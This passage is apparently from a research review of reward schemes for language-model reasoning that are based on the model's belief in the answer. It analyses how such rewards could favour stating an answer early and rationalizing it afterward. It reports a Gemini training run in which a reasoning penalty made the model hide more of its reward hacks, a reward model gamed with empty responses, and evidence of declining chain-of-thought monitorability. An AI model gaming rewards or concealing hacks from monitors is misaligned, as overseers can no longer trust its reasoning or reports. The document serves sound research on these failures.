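*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on questions about images, describes PACR's rescaling as covering all steps of all responses at once. Under that formula, the two first steps would get 1 and 0.73. The strength of the preference for early jumps therefore depends on an unreported number and on the rescaling, which the two papers describe differently.

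### When an extra reward is harmless

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here means choosing what to write next. In their method, *potential-based reward shaping*, every state *s* has a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and a move from *s* to *s*′ earns the bonus

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

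where γ is the discount factor that applies to all the other rewards. These bonuses telescope even with discounting, so a detour that returns to the same state can't earn a profit. If the potential is also zero in every final state, each policy collects the same total bonus from a given start, and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

The natural potential for PACR is the log probability of the correct answer. With γ = 1, PACR's gain has exactly the required form. With γ = 0.9, it lacks the required γ in front of Φ(*s*′). For example, if the log probability starts at −5 and rises by 4, Ng's discounted bonuses add up to 4.34 over four steps, whether the rise comes at step one or step four. PACR's discounted gains add up to 4 if the rise comes at step one and 2.92 if it comes at step four.

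Even with γ = 1, PACR doesn't set the potential to zero at the end, so responses with a higher final belief receive more reward. This will usually agree with the outcome reward, since a model that is sure of the correct answer tends to give it, but the theorem no longer guarantees this agreement. The rescaling departs further from the theorem because it divides by a range that depends on the other sampled responses and differs from step to step, so the bonuses no longer telescope.

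Sparse-PACR doesn't fit the form at all. If belief falls sharply in one step and recovers over four smaller ones, the response scores 0.8 even though belief ends where it began.

Unlike Yoon and colleagues, Xie (2026) claims the theorem's guarantee in *TIPS*, for a shaped reward used to train models that search for information over several turns.

The guarantee wouldn't rule out rationalization anyway. If one policy reasons its way to every correct answer and another picks the same answers first and then defends them, both earn the same outcome reward, and harmless shaping leaves them ranked equally.

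### The proof behind PACR

Yoon and colleagues prove that, on average, steps written by an ideal reasoner raise belief in the correct answer or leave it unchanged. Their ideal reasoner, which they call the oracle, is the same model given the correct answer.

Let *Y* be the correct answer and *h* the next step. Everything below also depends on the question and the earlier steps, which the notation leaves out.

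1. By definition, the gain is *C* = log [*p*(*Y* | *h*) / *p*(*Y*)], the log of belief after the step over belief before it.
2. Bayes' rule gives *p*(*Y* | *h*) = *p*(*h* | *Y*) *p*(*Y*) / *p*(*h*).
3. Substituting this into the first line cancels *p*(*Y*) and leaves *C* = log [*p*(*h* | *Y*) / *p*(*h*)].
4. The average of *C* over the steps the oracle would write is Σ *p*(*h* | *Y*) log [*p*(*h* | *Y*) / *p*(*h*)]. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ, and it is never negative.

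Suppose the model's belief in the correct answer is 20%, and it is equally likely to write step A, which raises belief to 36%, or step B, which lowers it to 4%. By Bayes' rule, the oracle writes A with probability 0.5 × 0.36 / 0.20 = 90%. The gains are 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, so the oracle's average gain is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37.

The model that doesn't know the answer writes A and B equally often, and its average gain is −0.51. By the same algebra, the average gain from a model's own steps is never positive if its beliefs obey Bayes' rule. The proof therefore describes a reasoner that already knows the answer, unlike the model in training.

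Yoon and colleagues connect rising belief to good reasoning by assuming that a capable model writes faithful, logical steps once it knows the answer. They support this by noting that "modern LLMs excel at rationalization". That ability is a strange reason to trust the text, since a model can write a coherent path to an answer it reached another way. None of the four lines uses the assumption, so they hold for any text that knowing the answer makes more likely, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

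The second line also assumes that a model with the answer in its prompt behaves as Bayes' rule would predict from its behavior without the answer, but real models may not be that consistent.

### A leaked answer and a useful theorem

The third line of the proof shows that a step's reward increases with how much its probability would rise if the model were given the answer. Having the answer would make some insights more probable, but also some rationalizations.

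Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the model's belief in 5050 is 5%. The next step in one response is "The answer must be 5050." In another, it is the observation that the numbers form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101. If each step is 19 times as likely to come from the oracle as from the uninformed model, each raises belief to 95%, and the formula gives both a gain of 2.94, even though the first only leaks the answer and the second helps derive it.

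However, only the scoring program sees the correct answer. The model doesn't see it while writing, so it can leak the answer only by guessing. If it guesses in line with its belief, it is right 5% of the time. For beliefs to stay consistent, a wrong guess must lower belief in 5050 to about 0.26%, a gain of −2.94. The average gain from guessing is −2.65, while the pairing step has a positive gain whenever the model writes it. On hard questions, PACR's raw gains therefore discourage stating an unsupported answer.

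They discourage it much less when the model is nearly always right, because guesses then rarely fail and discounting favors stating the answer at once. The raw gains are tiny, only 0.04 for a rise from 95% to 99%, but the rescaling stretches even a tiny range to run from 0 to 1. If all eight responses are correct, their outcome advantages are zero and the model can learn only from this bonus. This is where Dense-PACR could most easily teach a model to state its answer first and explain it afterward. The answer would be correct and the explanation might be sound, but the model wouldn't have needed the explanation to reach the answer. This follows from the formulas, but Yoon and colleagues didn't test whether it happens.

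### Three observational checks

Yoon and colleagues also studied whether rising belief goes with good reasoning in several open models they had not trained with PACR, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

A larger share of steps had positive gains in responses that ended correctly than in responses that ended wrongly. This is weak evidence, because the proof implies a similar result even when the reasoning is poor. If a model samples its final answer from its own beliefs, the responses that end correctly have the same distribution as the oracle's, so belief in the correct answer should rise on average in those responses.

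The next comparison avoids this problem by using only correct responses. GPT-5 rated how logical each one was, and the coherent responses had a larger share of positive gains than those that reached the answer through flawed or irrelevant steps. This is the best of the three checks, and it fits Gai and colleagues' finding that gradually growing belief is associated with fewer logical flaws. But the comparison shows only a correlation, and training on a signal can weaken its link to the quality it indicated before.

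Finally, when GPT-5 judged which of two steps from correct responses was more critical, it picked the one with the larger gain more often than chance. But its instructions told it to prefer a step that moves the reasoning closer to the predicted answer or "locks in" that answer, and simply stating the answer does that too. The printed examples are more persuasive. In one, the model introduces Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients, and the step has a gain of 4.83, which means it made the correct answer about 125 times as probable. But RePro's lowest-scoring passage also introduced a useful formula, so an insight may raise belief at once or only after the model has applied it.

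### Results against Dr. GRPO

Yoon and colleagues' baseline is Dr. GRPO, the variant that omits division by the standard deviation. They trained three models on mathematics problems and report averages over three random seeds. The table gives mean accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Dr. GRPO | Sparse-PACR | Dense-PACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
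| Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 55.3% | 57.6% |

Dense-PACR leads for every model, but much of its lead comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on it rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, a difference of four problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average improvement was about 0.4 percentage points for that model, 0.6 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B, which improved by 8.2 points on a set of olympiad problems.

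The results table doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds. Every trained model's AIME score equals a whole number of problems out of 30. Averages of three runs would usually include some fractional numbers of problems, so these scores may come from single runs.

The researchers also tried subtracting the group average from the discounted sums, which penalizes steps with below-average gains. Accuracy rose faster at first but leveled off below what the usual rescaling reached. They attribute this to reduced exploration.

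In the follow-up on questions about images, PACR averaged 44.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 52.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.6% and 51.5% for GRPO. During training, PACR's responses also became substantially shorter than GRPO's. The model could have dropped padding or settled on an answer sooner, and it's impossible to tell which from length alone.

### Paying only for new highs

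Good reasoning sometimes lowers belief for a while, for instance when a model tries a method that doesn't work. *Marginal Information Gain*, a reward from *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026), ignores such dips. It compares belief after each step with the highest level so far:

*g*ₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ)

This is meant to stop a model from lowering its belief just to earn a reward for raising it again. The invented response below starts from a belief of 5% and includes one detour.

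| Step | Belief afterward | Log gain | Gain above previous best | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Promising idea | 20% | +1.39 | 1.39 | +15 |
| 2. Detour | 5% | −1.39 | 0 | −15 |
| 3. Return | 20% | +1.39 | 0 | +15 |
| 4. Solution | 80% | +1.39 | 1.39 | +60 |

Both kinds of gain add up to 2.77, the same as for a direct route from 5% to 20% to 80%. The detour lowers the total only if the reward discounts later gains. With PACR's sum and a discount factor of 0.9, the response with the detour would earn 2.27 and the direct one 2.63.

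Marginal Information Gain's total process reward is the model's *highest* belief in the correct answer minus its starting belief, regardless of when each new high occurs. A response that reaches 80% and then ends with a wrong answer therefore keeps its full process reward, and only the outcome reward counts against it. The paper presents the method as a way to credit individual steps, but its printed formulas add up the gains and give every token of the reasoning the same advantage, so a detour gets as much credit as the step that solves the problem.

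The researchers compared ways of adding up belief on 84 grade-school problems. They estimated the true value of a state by having the model finish the solution from there 32 times. Marginal Information Gain had a correlation of 0.671 with these estimates, and final belief minus initial belief had 0.670. Final belief alone did better, at 0.827. The solutions averaged fewer than three steps, which left little room for detours, so the test provides almost no evidence about them.

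The training results don't isolate the reward's effect, because the method also trains the model to imitate its own correct responses. On a set of English-language questions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.0% before training, 62.0% with GRPO and 73.0% with the full method. On AIME 2025, the full method scored 13.3%, but it scored 0% without the imitation training.

### Judging whole attempts

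Measuring belief less often can make a reward penalize detours less. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MRT. MRT divides the reasoning into *episodes* at words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to mark a new attempt. An episode's progress is the model's chance of answering correctly if it has to stop after the episode, minus its chance if it has to stop before it.

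An episode's progress depends only on how likely a correct answer is at its start and at its end. If the four steps in the table formed one episode, its progress would be 75 percentage points, and the dip in the middle wouldn't affect the reward. If the detour were its own episode, its progress would be −15 points. But a failed attempt can still make progress if it makes a correct answer more likely, perhaps by ruling something out.

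Progress telescopes like PACR's undiscounted gains, so its total doesn't depend on timing. But Qu and colleagues use it as a substitute for minimizing *cumulative regret*, which is the gap between the model's chance of success and an ideal solver's after each episode, summed over all episodes. This sum is smaller if the model can answer correctly sooner, so the underlying goal does favor early answers, provided they are correct.

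Qu and colleagues distinguish this from rewarding short responses. They warn that training a model to succeed in the fewest tokens can cause it to "prematurely 'commit' to an answer" when people use it. Their results are consistent with the warning but don't test it directly. Their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model averaged 54.5% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Training with a length penalty lowered the average to 50.8%, while GRPO alone raised it to 55.0% and MRT raised it to 55.9%. The paper's claim that MRT improves accuracy two to three times as much as GRPO is based on the ratio of these small gains.

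MRT also had the lowest regret on AIME 2025 at every token budget tested, including budgets up to twice as long as in training. Its models thus needed fewer tokens to reach a state from which they could answer correctly. Either better reasoning or deciding sooner could explain this.

### Penalizing the steps that add little

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines gains above the previous best with a length penalty. Its method, SWAP, divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens. A response longer than the median correct response in its group receives a total penalty equal to the excess length divided by the median. For example, a 6,000-token response in a group with a median of 4,000 tokens receives a total penalty of 0.5.

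SWAP then divides the penalty among the steps in proportion to exp(−*g*/τ), where *g* is the change in log probability since the previous step and τ controls how uneven the division is. With τ = 1, the detour in the table would receive 84% of the penalty and each of the other steps about 5%. The detour's tokens also receive part of the rewards for later steps, which reduces the effect. Step rewards apply only to correct responses, so an incorrect response gets no credit for partial progress.

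This rule gives a successful check a large share of the penalty. Suppose a check raises a model's belief in the correct answer from 95% to 99%. The gain is only 0.04, so the check's share of the penalty would be almost four times that of a step that raised belief from 20% to 80%. Yet the check might have been a real test, like the divisions that confirmed 223 was prime. The formula treats it like padding because both leave belief nearly unchanged. SWAP could therefore remove checks that would have let a model change its answer, along with empty justification.

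Only 4% of the steps the researchers measured raised the probability of the correct answer by more than 0.5. They take this as a sign that much of the reasoning is redundant, and their results largely support this interpretation. The table shows average accuracy and length on five mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
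|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Step rewards only | 45.4% | 4,004 |
| Outcome and gains, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Same, with penalty spread evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Compared with spreading the penalty evenly, concentrating it on low-gain steps cut about 1,200 tokens without lowering average accuracy. Most of the removed text was therefore unnecessary for answering these problems. But without the outcome reward, accuracy fell below that of the original model.

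SWAP normally gives the step rewards a weight of 0.3. When the weight rose above about 0.4, accuracy on the AIME problems dropped sharply. At a weight of 1.0, responses to AIME 2025 problems averaged 1,318 tokens, compared with 4,627 at the normal weight. Li and colleagues conclude that too strong a penalty begins to remove steps the model needs.

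## Ways to look decided early without reasoning better

A reward based on a belief curve improves reasoning only if the curve rises because the reasoning got better. The second premise of the case against such rewards is that a model can also settle on an answer early without reasoning any better. The third is that training leads models to do this.

A model's belief in its final answer can rise early in at least four ways. The model can reason soundly but reach the answer sooner, state an answer near the start of the text, work out the answer internally before writing, or keep its first impression as its final answer. Of the four, only sound reasoning that reaches the answer sooner is clearly what developers want.

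One example is the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 467. Adding the 333 multiples of 3 to the 200 multiples of 5 gives 533, a tempting answer that is wrong because it counts the 66 multiples of 15 twice.

### Four routes to early belief

Suppose a model used to try small cases for half a page before finding the overlap, but after training it subtracts the overlap almost immediately. Its belief in 467 now rises earlier because the useful step comes earlier. This raises CoVo's reward and a discounted sum of gains like PACR's. An outcome reward also encourages the change if the shorter path leaves less room for mistakes. To check that the model uses the step, researchers could change the 66 in the text to another number and let the model continue. Either the final answer should change or the model should identify the error. Its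 accuracy without reasoning should be about the same as before training.

A model can also open with "The answer is 467" and derive the number afterward. Belief in 467 then jumps after one sentence, whether the number was calculated or guessed, because a model that has to answer at once can copy what it has just written. Under CoVo's linear formula with ten states, a response that names its answer in the first step can score 0.9 even if the model favored another answer beforehand. Rewards for correct-answer belief increase only when the stated answer is right, so guessing lowers the reward on average when the model is unsure. An outcome reward doesn't depend on the order of the text, but it does discourage early statements if wrong ones tend to mislead the reasoning that follows. Researchers could detect early answer statements that inflate belief by deleting the sentence that states the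 answer and measuring the belief curve again. If belief in 467 stays low until the text subtracts 66, the early belief came from the deleted sentence. If belief stays high throughout, the model had another source for the answer.

The model might have worked out the answer internally. A neural network does a lot of computation for every token it reads, so a capable model could subtract the 66 without writing anything. Its belief in 467 would then be high from the question alone, which is when CoVo's score is highest. PACR would give little reward because belief would have little room to rise. An outcome reward would reinforce the internal work to the extent that it produced correct answers. Rising accuracy when the model is told not to write any reasoning would be evidence for this route, provided the problems are new, since a model can memorize the answers to its training questions. A model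 that takes this route has become more capable, but its written reasoning hasn't improved and may no longer be necessary.

Finally, a model might favor 533 as soon as it reads the question and give that as its answer. It could write out both counts, add them and stop. If it favored 533 throughout, CoVo would give this response the same full score as one in which the model had worked out 467 internally. PACR would give little or no reward, because the model's belief in 467 doesn't rise. An outcome reward would be zero here, but full on a question where the model's first impression is right. To detect this, researchers would have to look at questions where the model's first answer is wrong and count how often it ends up with the right one.

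The invented figures below are for 100 questions. They assume that the model never abandons a correct first answer and that it repeats any wrong one it fails to correct.

| Model | First answer correct | Wrong first answers corrected | Final accuracy | First answer matches final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 30 of 50 | 80% | 70% |
| After, sooner sound reasoning | 50 | 30 of 50 | 80% | 70% |
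| After, more internal work | 75 | 5 of 25 | 80% | 95% |
| After, first impressions kept | 50 | 10 of 50 | 60% | 90% |

Agreement between the first and final answers rises in both of the last two rows, so agreement alone can't distinguish a more capable model from a more stubborn one. The number of correct first answers can distinguish them. Final accuracy would also identify the stubborn model in this example, but it might not in practice. If training made the model's first answers slightly better but also made the model correct fewer of its mistakes, final accuracy could stay the same.

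The table has no row for early statements because they can accompany any of the other rows. A model that states its answer in the first line got it from internal work, a first impression, or a guess it made while writing.

### Why first impressions can win within a group

GRPO compares several responses from the same model to the same question. Everything the model computes before its first word is the same for all of them, so no response can get a higher reward because more of the work was done in advance. Training can increase the work done before writing only indirectly, when updates that reinforce something else also change what the model computes while reading the question.

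All the responses also start from the same initial belief, but they don't all end with the answer it favors. Suppose the model initially gives 533 a 60% chance of being right and 467 a 40% chance, and that in every response, belief in that response's final answer rises in even steps to 100%.

| Final answer | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 533 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
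| 467 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Suppose the reward is the average own-answer belief, and two of four responses end in 533 and two in 467. If the 533 responses score higher, GRPO gives them an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The 467 responses may contain better reasoning, but their belief curves start lower whatever their text says. The update makes 533 more likely. If it also raises the model's initial belief in 533, the gap will be wider the next time the model sees the question.

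This loop follows from the arithmetic, but no experiment described so far has tested for it. It also depends on tracking the model's belief in its own answer. If we track belief in the correct answer instead, every response starts at the same 40%, and those that end in 533 finish with a low score.

A response can benefit from this bias even if its reasoning is sound. If the first impression had been 467, the bias would have favored the correct answer. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how often first impressions are right.

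### What a correctness reward changes

Adding a reward for correct answers reverses the outcome of this example. If a correct answer earns 1 and average belief has a weight of 0.1, the responses ending in 467 receive 1.07 and those ending in 533 receive 0.08.

When every response in a group is correct, only the bonus distinguishes them. If the question has one correct answer, they all give the same one, so their own-answer curves start at the same value and the bonus can't favor first impressions. It can only favor responses in which belief rose sooner once the writing began, either because the useful step came earlier or because the text stated the answer earlier.

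The risk is greater when every response in a group is wrong. The model starts out believing some wrong answers more than others, and an own-answer bonus favors the one it believed first. The Entropy Trend Reward avoids this by giving every wrong answer the same reward of −1. CoVo can't do that because it has no answer key.

A model might also learn a general habit of keeping its first impression, which would earn a bonus on some questions and lower accuracy on others. With a weight of 0.1 and a belief score between 0 and 1, the habit can gain at most 0.1 per question, so it increases total reward only where reasoning raises accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. On the easy science questions that Lanham and colleagues used, reasoning didn't raise accuracy at all. On grade-school word problems, the first chain-of-thought prompts raised it by 31 points, so the habit would have lost at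 least three times as much reward as it could gain. This calculation weights all questions equally, but GRPO rescales each group's rewards separately, so the small bonus has the most influence on easy questions, where most responses are correct and the habit lowers accuracy least.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model may be too small to discourage odd new habits. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its responses by stating an answer, and the trained model always does. This change alone adds log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, to the total drift of a response. At a coefficient of 0.001, the value Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used in *Stop Summation*, the added penalty is less than 0.005. A belief bonus with a weight of 0.1 could easily exceed that.

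Keeping a first impression would usually add even less drift. If the reference model already ends in 533 on 60% of its attempts, always ending there adds only log(1/0.6), or about 0.5, to the drift. Changes in the model's internal computation don't directly add to the penalty, because it compares only the probabilities of the text. Drift penalties of this size therefore do little to prevent any of the four routes, though a much larger coefficient would restrict them and probably slow useful learning too.

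### How much models can do without writing

A model can solve a problem internally only if the solution fits into the computation it does before writing, so some problems are too hard to solve this way. The model can still form a first impression of those problems, but it will be wrong more often than on easier ones.

This limit has moved quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task takes people when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 50% chance of completing it without a chain of thought. The estimate is roughly 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly all of the test tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had made a median forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

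Better pretraining seems to be one cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the version that exists before any reinforcement learning, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 10 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Some changes in architecture had a similar effect.

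The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity. It also suggests that looped transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly, can increase this ability further, and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. They call both of their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute also report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening,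 some faster than they had anticipated.

These findings support the second premise, at least for capable models and moderately difficult problems. They show that a model can often have a correct answer before it writes, so it may not need the text to be accurate. They are much weaker evidence for the third premise, because the ability came largely from pretraining and architecture, and none of these studies rewarded a model for believing its answer early. Such a reward might make a model use the ability more often, or it might have no effect because the model already uses it whenever it can.

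### A reward that taught a model to plan and not solve

Better evidence for the third premise comes from experiments in which models learned to exploit a score for reasoning steps. Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then used it to train Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 math problems. They first credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

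In an example from the paper, a nine-step response begins with three planning steps, followed by six solution steps that include several errors. The planning steps receive advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps receive negative advantages. The reward model had scored two of those solution steps well, at 0.90 and 0.70, but the low scores of later steps outweigh their own. The update therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and models trained this way learned to think about the problem without ever solving it.

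Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Neither the small drift penalty nor an added correctness reward on a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse.

The researchers then changed credit assignment so that each step received approximately the lowest score from that step onward, and steps after the worst one received almost nothing. A response could no longer build up a large reward by collecting high-scoring steps. With this change, the model averaged 49.3% without using any known answers, slightly better than the 48.3% it averaged with an outcome reward alone. Step scores also let it reach the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps.

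But those averages come from the best saved version of each model, and training on step scores alone eventually failed again. Around training step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had started to produce empty responses or irrelevant ones like "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The reward model gave these high scores because its input for each step didn't show that the response ended there.

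A correctness reward on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, and the combination gave the best average, 53.3%. But when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with another model, training collapsed at step 365. Only a few updates earlier, the model had begun to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in correct answers. The correctness reward couldn't discourage these responses because their answers were correct. For the same reason, it wouldn't discourage a model from stating a correct answer early and then writing an unnecessary defense of it.

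The planning shortcut probably wouldn't work with most belief-based rewards. It depended on scores that could keep adding up, while PACR's undiscounted gains sum to the final value minus the starting value, and CoVo's consistency is a share that can't exceed 1. The Entropy Trend Reward is more vulnerable to it, since extra steps after an early fall in entropy can add to the total. The closest parallel to this report's question is the run in which Xiong and colleagues used this reward without requiring correct answers and the model got worse at mathematics. However, the reward measured uncertainty rather than the content of the text.

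### When Google's training penalized the reasoning text

Another case shows how a score can change what a model writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives more details in a passage quoted in a LessWrong post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

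During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google also looked at a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

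The figures measure different things, but a rough calculation can relate them. Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times at the start, 112 of them silently. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, there would be 1,260 at the end, 459 of them silent and 801 mentioned. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%. Terminology fell by much more, 61%, so the model may also have used fewer of these words when it did mention a hack. The calculation is rough because the solution features only indirectly indicate how many hacks there were.

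Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. The episode is strong evidence that pressure on reasoning text can stop the text from showing the behavior it is supposed to reveal.

It carries over only in part to rewards for early belief. Google's penalty applied to the content of the text, so the model could avoid it by leaving something out. A reward based on a belief curve depends on the model's words only through their effect on its belief. A model that wrote "I'm sure it's 533, and here is why" would lose no reward for doing so, and might gain some under own-answer belief. Such a reward therefore creates no obvious incentive to hide an early decision, though the text could still become less important to the answer.

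In all these cases, training raised a score without improving what the score was supposed to measure. Belief-based rewards are vulnerable to this for a reason the others were not. Cheng and colleagues' reward model stayed fixed while the model it scored changed, but in CoVo the probabilities come from the model in training, so an update changes both the responses and how they are scored. The model can score higher because it writes better steps or because it gives higher probabilities to the same answers after the same steps.

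### Scores that make the text matter more

Rewarding a chain of thought doesn't always damage it. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes a way to predict the effect from the rewards for the reasoning text and for the final output. In some cases, a model can write high-scoring text only by doing the right computation, which also improves its output. Training then reinforces reasoning that is both useful and transparent. In the researchers' tests on two tasks, one involving hidden backdoors in code and the other tracking a series of coin flips, the predictions matched how easy the trained models were to monitor.

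Sound reasoning that comes earlier would fit this favorable case, since the step that raises the model's belief also produces the correct answer. In the other three routes, the model can raise its belief without writing any useful step, so they don't fit.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) presents a reward that works almost in the opposite direction from CoVo. It favors reasoning with high *mutual information* with the model's output, meaning that knowing the reasoning greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. Bakker and Anwar first tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it or optimized it against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. In models without such damage, the reasoning also became more relevant to the final answer. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, but the accompanying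 paper acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

For a given question, the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer can't exceed the uncertainty about the answer before the reasoning starts. If a model always answers 533, there is no uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero whatever the reasoning contains, but CoVo would give that model its highest score. If the model is evenly split between 533 and 467, and its reasoning fully determines which one it gives, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69.

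A model could score well even on this measure without reasoning well. It could pick one of the two numbers at random in its first sentence and spend the rest of the text defending it. The text as a whole would still reveal the answer completely, so the mutual information would again be 0.69.

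## What rewarding only correct answers does to reasoning

Most belief-based methods add their reward to an outcome reward. If rewarding correct answers is enough to make a model settle on an answer early or stop relying on the reasoning it writes, we can't attribute those effects entirely to a reward for early belief.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline on 40 kinds of puzzle in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. On about half of them, training made the reasoning less important to the answer.

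### Importance and sufficiency

Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a form of early answering. The researchers cut a chain of thought after each token *k* and compute *p*ₖ, the probability the model then gives to its own final answer. They compare this with *p*_T, the probability after all *T* tokens:

CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model ends 99% sure of its answer. If its belief stays at 10% until the last moment, CIR is about 0.72 bits. If its belief jumps from 10% to 99% halfway through, CIR is 0.36 bits, and if it stays at 90% until the last moment, only 0.03 bits.

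CIR, like Lanham and colleagues' area over the curve, shows whether the model needed the later text to reach its answer, but it doesn't show whether an error in that text would have changed the answer.

The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the text points to an answer by itself. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears word for word, then have GPT-4o-mini follow the remaining text to a conclusion, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two conclusions match and 0 otherwise. A low score means the text is vague. A high score doesn't rule out rationalization, because a clear defense of an answer chosen in advance would also score high.

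### Forty puzzles

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of tasks that a program can generate and score, including geometry, word sorting, matrix operations and small sudokus. The researchers chose tasks that their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, could solve some of the time. They used GRPO with 20,000 examples per task and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which Yu and colleagues take to mean that the model had effectively decided before it started reasoning. To test whether the reasoning was needed, they trained separate models to answer the same puzzles directly. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the reasoning models were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the direct ones, but they were 18 points more accurate on the other tasks.

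This is good evidence that some models learned to solve puzzles without using their reasoning, but weaker evidence of rationalization, because some of the text hardly argued for anything. On a geometry task, one model went from explaining what a triangle's orthocenter is to writing only that one should use the formula for it. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, a Llama model eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, CIR correlated strongly with the length of the text (0.7). A low CIR in this study may therefore often mean that the model wrote very little, rather than a long defense of its answer.

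Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, though this isn't a strict threshold. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. CIR also rose on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, although in another experiment a model's reasoning on Countdown vanished under outcome training. Model size seemed to matter too. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally rose for the 7-billion-parameter model.

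### What the remedies changed

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, write clear solutions to eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in a few of these solutions, but not the final answers. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

| Solutions imitated | CIR | SR |
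|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without imitation and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of solutions. Written reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but the original model rarely produced useful reasoning, so an outcome reward had little of it to reinforce.

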